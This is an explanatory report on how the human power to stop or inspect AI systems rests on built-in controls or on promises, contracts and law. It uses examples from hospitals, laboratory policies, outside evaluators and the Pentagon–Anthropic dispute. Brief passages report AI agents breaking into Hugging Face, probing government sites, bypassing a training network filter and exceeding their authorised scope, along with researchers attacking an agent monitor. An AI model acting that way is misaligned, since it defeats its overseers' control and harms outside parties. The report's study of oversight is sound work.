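# Architectural and contractual guarantees of human override and inspection of AI systems

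## What override and inspection rights can rest on

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or are responsible for what they do, often have some right to stop, overrule or inspect them. A hospital may have the right to suspend a program that ranks its patients by urgency. A regulator may have the right to read a company's test records. These rights tend to matter when something has gone wrong and the parties no longer agree, so people may discover only then that a right depended on the other side's cooperation.

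Override means stopping an AI system, blocking one of its actions or replacing its decision, in time to make a difference. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in digital and physical environments, holds that approval must come before any irreversible action, because a request made afterward only notifies the person and gives them no control. Approval can also come too early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start of a task gives nobody the power to intervene in the middle of it.

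Inspection means examining a system's software, weights, reasoning, logs or use well enough to check what somebody claims about it. Meeting that standard is most of the difficulty. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) observe that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditors can tell from the logs what happened. They also distinguish control, which operates before or during use and prevents failures, from oversight, which mostly sets policy or finds and repairs failures afterwards, and note that oversight can prevent failures only by acting through a control. Overseers therefore need both rights, because without override they can at best document the harm, and without inspection they have to guess when to intervene.

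### The parts of a system

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish theirs as "open weights" and cannot recall them afterwards. Others keep the weights and sell access through cloud deployment, where the model runs in a data centre operated by the vendor (the company that develops or supplies the model) or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, then never holds the weights. It can stop sending requests but cannot stop the model for anyone else, and it can inspect only the parts of the model that the vendor chooses to show.

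An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a browser, a file system or a mail account, that let it carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement. The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the conventional program that holds the mail account sends the email. An operator can therefore halt an agent by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces.

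### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

Whether anyone can stop an AI system, who may stop it, and what evidence justifies stopping it are separate questions, though talk of a "kill switch" conflates them. The first is technical and the second is about law and institutions, and a person can answer either one without answering the other.

Perez's framework divides the ability to stop an AI system into four parts. Technical affordances are the interruptions that are materially possible: what somebody can stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what risk of collateral harm. Interruption authority is the power to stop something under stated conditions, even over somebody's objection. The other two parts concern evidence. Epistemic triggers are the signals that suffice to justify stepping in, and epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a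 stop. Perez argues that a switch is an artifact while stopping is an institutional practice, so a law that requires a stop button, as the European Union's does for high-risk systems, leaves most of the practice unsettled.

His simplest case involves no AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. There was a marked stop button nearby that anyone was allowed to press, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they show that outcomes can differ greatly even with the same kind of button on the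 same machine.

In an oil refinery, the worker who sees a leak may not be the one with authority to shut the unit down, because US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". California changed its refinery standard after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Employers there must now give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The change gave weight to every employee's observations without requiring new shutdown equipment.

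Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They found no stop at all in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional, in that some practical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity. The proportions deserve some caution because they rest on language models' judgements about what could have happened. They also qualify the thesis, since they suggest that engineering is often what is lacking for agents, the newest and most worrying category, and authority to stop an agent does not help a person who has no technical means of doing so.

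The framework concerns stopping, but the questions also apply to inspection. A regulator may have full legal authority to demand a model's records but no staff who can interpret them, while an engineer at the vendor may read those records every day but have no authority to show them to anyone. There is also usually more than one rights holder (a person or body meant to be able to override or inspect). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into layers of staff, management, organisations, regulators and government, and people in different layers will not always want the same thing.

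### Promises and built-in controls

A contractual guarantee is a right that holds only while somebody keeps a promise. The term includes company policies, public commitments and operating procedures as well as contracts. An architectural guarantee follows from how the system is built and connected, and it holds even if a party doesn't want it to.

*SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, gives a worked example of an architectural guarantee, in which an agent handles purchasing for a company. The software suspends any purchase order above a declared value until a designated person approves, denies or modifies it. If no decision arrives within 600 seconds, the software denies the order. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person in this role a "gate", because nothing happens without a human contribution. The alternative is a "switch", where the system proceeds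 by default and a person can prevent, modify or override the result. If the person doesn't respond, an approval requirement blocks the order and a ten-minute veto window lets it through, though the two look much alike on a product sheet.

Even an approval gate guarantees only that someone clicks. Baum and Laux insist that a person in the right position still needs the capacity, information and authority to use it, and that someone who approves everything without judgement is not overseeing anything. The architecture in this example ensures that the system pauses, but whether anyone thinks during the pause still depends on promises.

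Those promises can depend on three things: the vendor, the deployment and the process.

A promise of override or inspection depends on the vendor when the vendor must act, or refrain from acting, for the right to work. It lapses if a new owner rewrites the policy, or if the company goes bankrupt and no one is left to keep the promise.

A guarantee's dependence on how the model is deployed is easier to overlook. A vendor may promise in good faith to monitor a model for misuse and block what it finds, using filters and logs on its own servers. If the customer then moves the model to a closed network that the vendor cannot see, those filters and logs no longer cover the model's use, even though the wording of the promise hasn't changed.

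An override or inspection right rests on process when it depends on people carrying out a procedure, such as a review before launch or a rota of engineers on call. The right lapses when the procedure is optional or nobody staffs it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a scenario of this kind, in which a programme buys AI for military targeting. The study found extensive guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed mechanism in the Pentagon's software acquisition instruction to verify that meaningful human oversight is technically enabled before the programme enters its execution phase. A conscientious manager would presumably check anyway, but the right to override then depends on having such a manager.

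Most real arrangements mix architectural and contractual guarantees, and the same control can be architectural for one party and contractual for another. Suppose a vendor can cut off any account within seconds from its own control room. The vendor has an architectural guarantee, but a customer who wants a misbehaving system cut off has to call the vendor's support line and rely on a clause in the contract.

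### A hospital with three ways to stop a model

In an invented example, a hospital uses a triage model that ranks emergency patients by urgency and sends the rankings to screens on the ward. The model runs on a server in the hospital's basement, and the vendor manages it over the internet. The hospital wants to be able to halt the model and considers three arrangements. A contract clause would require the vendor to suspend the model within an hour of a written request. A console, hosted as a web page on the vendor's servers, would give hospital staff a stop button. A breaker would be a device on the hospital's own network that all rankings must pass through, and opening it would keep them from reaching the screens.

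| What happens | Contract clause | Vendor's console | Hospital's breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor refuses | The model runs on; the hospital can sue | The vendor can lock the hospital's account | Still works |
| A new owner buys the vendor | The clause may bind the buyer, whose staff may never have read it | Works until the buyer retires it | Works, unless a new version sends rankings by another route |
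| The vendor changes its policy | Holds, unless the contract lets the vendor amend its terms | The vendor can add a condition, such as its own approval | Still works |
| The vendor loses its connection | The vendor agrees to stop the model and cannot reach it | The button does nothing and the model runs on | Still works |
| Hospital staff switch the control off | There is nothing to switch off, but staff may forget who can invoke it | Nobody has a working login on the night | Fails, perhaps unnoticed |

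In four of the five rows, the console depends on the vendor's goodwill or the vendor's connection. The hospital might still mistake it for a built-in control, because it has a button and on an ordinary day works faster than any letter to the vendor. If the model ran in the vendor's cloud rather than in the basement, a lost connection would instead stop the rankings, whether or not the hospital wanted that, and the hospital would need a way to keep working without them.

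The breaker does well on every row but the last. A technician fixing an outage could run a cable around it and forget to remove the cable. The next person to open the breaker would see its light change, but the rankings would keep coming. So the breaker is an architectural guarantee against the vendor, but against the hospital's own staff it is closer to an operating procedure. A patient or health regulator who relies on the hospital to open it when necessary has only the hospital's promise. It makes little sense to call a control architectural without saying who cannot bypass it.

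Even with the breaker, someone still has to decide whether a nurse may open it or only the head of department, and how many odd rankings justify doing so. Opening it does not help staff find out why the model ranked a patient low, since the vendor still holds the means to do so. An abrupt halt in a full emergency department also has its own risks if nobody has practised sorting patients by hand.

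### Code as a regulator

The idea that a built thing can constrain people as a rule does entered the study of computing mainly through the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, though Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) credits Joel Reidenberg with an important precursor in 1998. Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) describes four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he means the physical world as people find it. Online, software and hardware serve as the architecture. A site that requires a password regulates its visitors about as effectively as a statute would, and probably more so. His book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) made the argument famous and challenged the then-common belief that nobody could regulate the internet.

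Grimmelmann quotes Lessig's example of a neighbour's air-conditioned house that stands empty for the weekend. Trespass law and neighbourly norms both forbid breaking in, but they take effect afterwards. A lock takes effect during the attempt, and it doesn't depend on the burglar's good faith, a judge or anyone keeping watch. This is the core of the case for built-in controls.

Promises, by contrast, often come late and from the party that caused the trouble. The 2000 essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* recounts how a music program called RealJukebox secretly examined users' hard disks and reported back to its maker, RealNetworks. When this was discovered, the company first defended the practice, then promised to stop collecting such data. Users could not easily see the snooping while it was happening, and a promise alone would not make it easier to detect.

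Lessig, however, did not favour leaving these decisions to engineers. "The code regulates", he wrote, and people choose how it does so. He also warned against faith in any freedom that code guarantees, because code can change. An architectural guarantee lasts only until somebody with access to the system rebuilds it. People also get round such controls. Lessig's *Code 2.0* (2006) recalls that some car owners disabled the automatic seatbelts the US government once required in new cars. The government could have punished them but found this too politically damaging. Attackers are a worse problem. Perez describes malware, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, that was written to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

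A contract can allow for circumstances that software cannot take into account. Grimmelmann explains that a program applies rules its programmer fixed in advance, so only the facts the programmer thought of count, and nobody can plead special circumstances with it. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, in a critical discussion of Lessig's book, makes the same point with a speed bump, which enforces a limit that a sign only requests and may cause deaths by delaying an ambulance. A contract can instead require what is "reasonable". It can also forbid a purpose, such as using a triage model to decide which patients are worth the money. A network filter could not detect that purpose, because the patient records going in and the rankings coming out would be the same. The parties can amend a contract in an afternoon without rebuilding anything. A contract can also oblige a vendor to keep its logs,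 explain a failure and pay for the harm, none of which the hospital could get from a breaker.

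## Laboratories' promises to pause and to admit outside evaluators

A party to a contract can sue if the other side breaks it. When an AI company announces that it will pause under certain conditions or let outsiders examine its work, there is usually no other party, so the people who rely on the announcement can only complain if the company changes its mind. Several of these promises are now old enough to compare with what the companies later did.

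### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set safeguards for each level of model capability, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the pledge also covered deployment. A second version, published in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

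Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the most demanding safety requirements, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following on its own.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then hold back development and deployment until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic would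 then delay until its own precautions were as good as theirs. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, where a pause would hurt Anthropic most and where people outside the company might most want one. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is in the lead.

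Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day, saying that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Claude models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and more powerful models exist by the time a slower laboratory trial ends. The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for future models. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive made a similar point to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI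 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The mast is an awkward image for the company's case. Odysseus had his crew tie him up before he heard the Sirens because he knew he would want to be free once he heard them. A critic can argue that competition was likewise always going to be the main temptation to carry on, so a promise to pause that gives way to competition was never worth much. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and falls behind, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before competition had tested it.

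In Anthropic's favor, it mentions and rejects the option of keeping the pledge in name while defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. To meet the old policy, it also built better classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and in May 2025 it put a whole level of safeguards into effect at what it calls reasonable cost. Anthropic kept to the policy while it was affordable and rewrote it when the next steps looked too expensive to take alone.

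Anthropic broke no rule by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose board members. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's list shows three more versions by 26 May 2026. Some of those revisions may be minor, but anyone who relies on the policy has to keep checking which version is in force.

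### The pauses of August and September 2026

Companies sometimes pause work without a legal order. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

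OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

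This is evidence that some companies will slow down even while their competitors carry on. Shelving a release costs money, and no statute or court required it. The companies were under considerable public pressure at the time, but that is the only enforcement a voluntary promise has, and here it may have worked.

The pauses show that a company can stop its own training and is sometimes willing to, but nobody else gained the right to make it stop. OpenAI chose when to pause, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge. Outsiders learned of the pauses largely from the companies' own announcements and had little way to check that training had stopped. A promise to pause therefore depends on some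 form of inspection, which itself rests mostly on the companies' promises.

### Government testing before release

The first promises of access were loose. In 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* summarises these as commitments to prioritise safety, share information with government and others, and be open about what their models could and could not do. None of this required a company to give anyone access to a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain that November, leading developers went further and agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported the following April that most of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.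 The agreement carried no penalty, so the institute could do little more than repeat its request.

Outside evaluators' access improved once the parties wrote down what it meant. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* quotes the central term, under which the institute would get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". Because the memoranda specify who gets access and when, it is at least possible to tell when a company has failed to comply.

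Perez notes that the laboratories' voluntary testing agreements survived the institute's conversion in 2025 into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that by May 2026 the government had similar arrangements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest, and Perez traces the government's leverage to these agreements. The promise to admit outside evaluators has held better than the pledge to pause, probably in part because it is less burdensome. A test before launch usually takes some staff time and perhaps delays a product.

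However, laboratories still give the government access voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI (the most capable models) expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Testing before release can also come too late, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more intrusive kind of inspection, in which every leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared it with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic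 to it immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day.

Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as an example, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Gyges argues that it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has there. The comparison with banks is weakest on that last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

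Gyges wrote before the terms were public. Anthropic's turned out to be fairly generous, but only after negotiation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic then became more open during the talks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's staff had begun work.

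OpenAI took longer. In September it published principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three mainly test how models behave, while Goodfire studies their internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own terms in unusual detail.

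| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; approved researchers | A handful of models, including their raw written reasoning; selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
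| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

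Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The assessors' contact with staff is a particular weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could see what employees discuss among themselves.

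These limits came soon after a dispute over contact with outsiders. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its policy on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the dismissals may hesitate to ask an assessor for a private conversation.

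OpenAI has told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some of the access is already substantial, as METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within it. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

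Altman's promise has failed, at least for now, because it was vague. "Employee-level" access could mean anything from reading every message on the company's network to having a desk and a borrowed laptop, and he set no date for granting it. OpenAI can therefore indefinitely describe a narrow pilot as a first step toward the promise. Anthropic defined the same words more specifically and has so far kept its promise to one evaluator. Its other evaluators have been given less. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

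On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI would have had little reason to invite this testing if it only wanted good publicity.

Access is still of little use to evaluators who don't have enough time. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

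### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for leaks is reasonable when visitors will see trade secrets, but a company could use the same power to turn away a persistent critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was behind a refusal.

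Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy restricts who may review its risk reports. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved may have neither a financial interest nor close personal relationships there. The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. It requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions, and in February it wrote that its current models did not yet require a review.

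METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and thinks that an accountant in the same position would have to step aside from many audits. That standard may be too strict for a field so small that most people able to assess frontier models will know people who build them, but the comparison does show how far the arrangement is from a financial audit.

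Financial ties between evaluators and laboratories are the more familiar problem. Transluce is taking nothing from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but it might hesitate to upset a business partner. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

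Refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent, because a company can also withhold access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. CalMatters reported the remark the following month. Even without a threat, an evaluator who expects to ask for more access in the spring has a reason to phrase the autumn report gently, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

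A company can also end an evaluator's access by not renewing it. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI ends after six weeks, and although both intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, they have not settled the details. If OpenAI decides not to continue, Transluce's access will end with the pilot. Similarly, no outside body can order Anthropic to keep METR as an evaluator.

The evaluators have negotiated some protection. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. At Anthropic, METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. These terms give readers some idea of what is missing. They also make interference embarrassing for a company, so they work best while the company cares about embarrassment.

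### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies' main undertakings are to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

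The government cannot enforce the accord. It is voluntary, and no statute makes a breach unlawful, sets a penalty or empowers an agency to investigate. A company that hired no auditor would break its word to the president and the public and might suffer politically, but a regulator could not fine it for breaking the accord, and a court could not order it to admit an auditor.

The accord also lets the companies decide how much an auditor sees. OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but he notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. A company can easily keep a promise to work with some evaluator on some terms, and can then cite it when people ask about a harder promise.

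### Turning promises into duties

A statute can take some of these choices away from the company, and lawmakers have started with the choice of whether to publish. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted when it rewrote its voluntary policy. Anthropic meets those requirements through separate documents, so changing the voluntary policy does not release it from them.

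California is creating a register of AI auditors and setting standards for them under SB 813 and AB 1405, and CalMatters reported in November that Governor Gavin Newsom had accelerated the work. A register gives the public some assurance about who the auditors are, but it doesn't by itself require companies to admit them. Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits of frontier developers a matter of law rather than company policy.

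A legal duty answers much of Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge. The company objected to holding back alone, and a legal duty also binds its competitors, at least those within the law's reach. A company also cannot repeal a law on its own. Perez argues for going further and giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence that would justify stopping a system.

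Lawmakers still have to decide who picks the auditor, because letting companies choose would leave Saurous's soft pressure in place even if audits were compulsory. A panel advising Newsom proposed in November that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Anthropic, which currently chooses its own evaluators, has suggested something similar for federal law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal, which would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Evaluators would be rated and assigned through a system designed to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient one.

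Even a licensed, state-assigned auditor with full access would be working with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results get less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents, the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

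## Usage clauses and cloud deployment in the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to limit what the US military could do with Claude. The government argued that a company with such views might switch the model off during a war. Anthropic said under oath that it could not do this. If that is true, it also had no way to enforce its limits.

### Two restrictions and a deadline

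American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Most of what the public knows about the later dispute comes from court papers, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order rests largely on facts both sides accept. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

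The two prohibitions caused little trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

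In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic wrote that it restricted fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable for them, and mass domestic surveillance because it violates fundamental rights. Better models could remove only the objection to autonomous weapons.

The word "lawful" mattered most for surveillance. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* explains that the government can legally buy Americans' location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers. Anthropic feared that AI would make this scattered data much more powerful, and asked for a clause against collecting it in bulk. The Pentagon refused. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said that the department does not engage in unlawful surveillance with or without AI, which did not address Anthropic's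 concern about surveillance that the law permits.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to a later declaration by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it.

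Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that already depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. On the same day Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

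Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million agreement with Anthropic. On 9 March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes.

### Who could switch Claude off

Michael had set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

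He had two incidents in mind. At a meeting in December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. Later, in a conversation with a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. The first incident supports his argument better, because an officer with minutes to act would not want to wait for someone at Anthropic to answer the phone, even if the call could only have loosened the restrictions.

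Anthropic replied with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to the court's summary, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model with prompts that imitate real uses, compare its answers with those of people and other baselines, and decide whether to approve it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in place, its weights do not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so to update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same testing and needs the Pentagon's approval.

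Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company repeated these main points to the federal appeals court in Washington in April.

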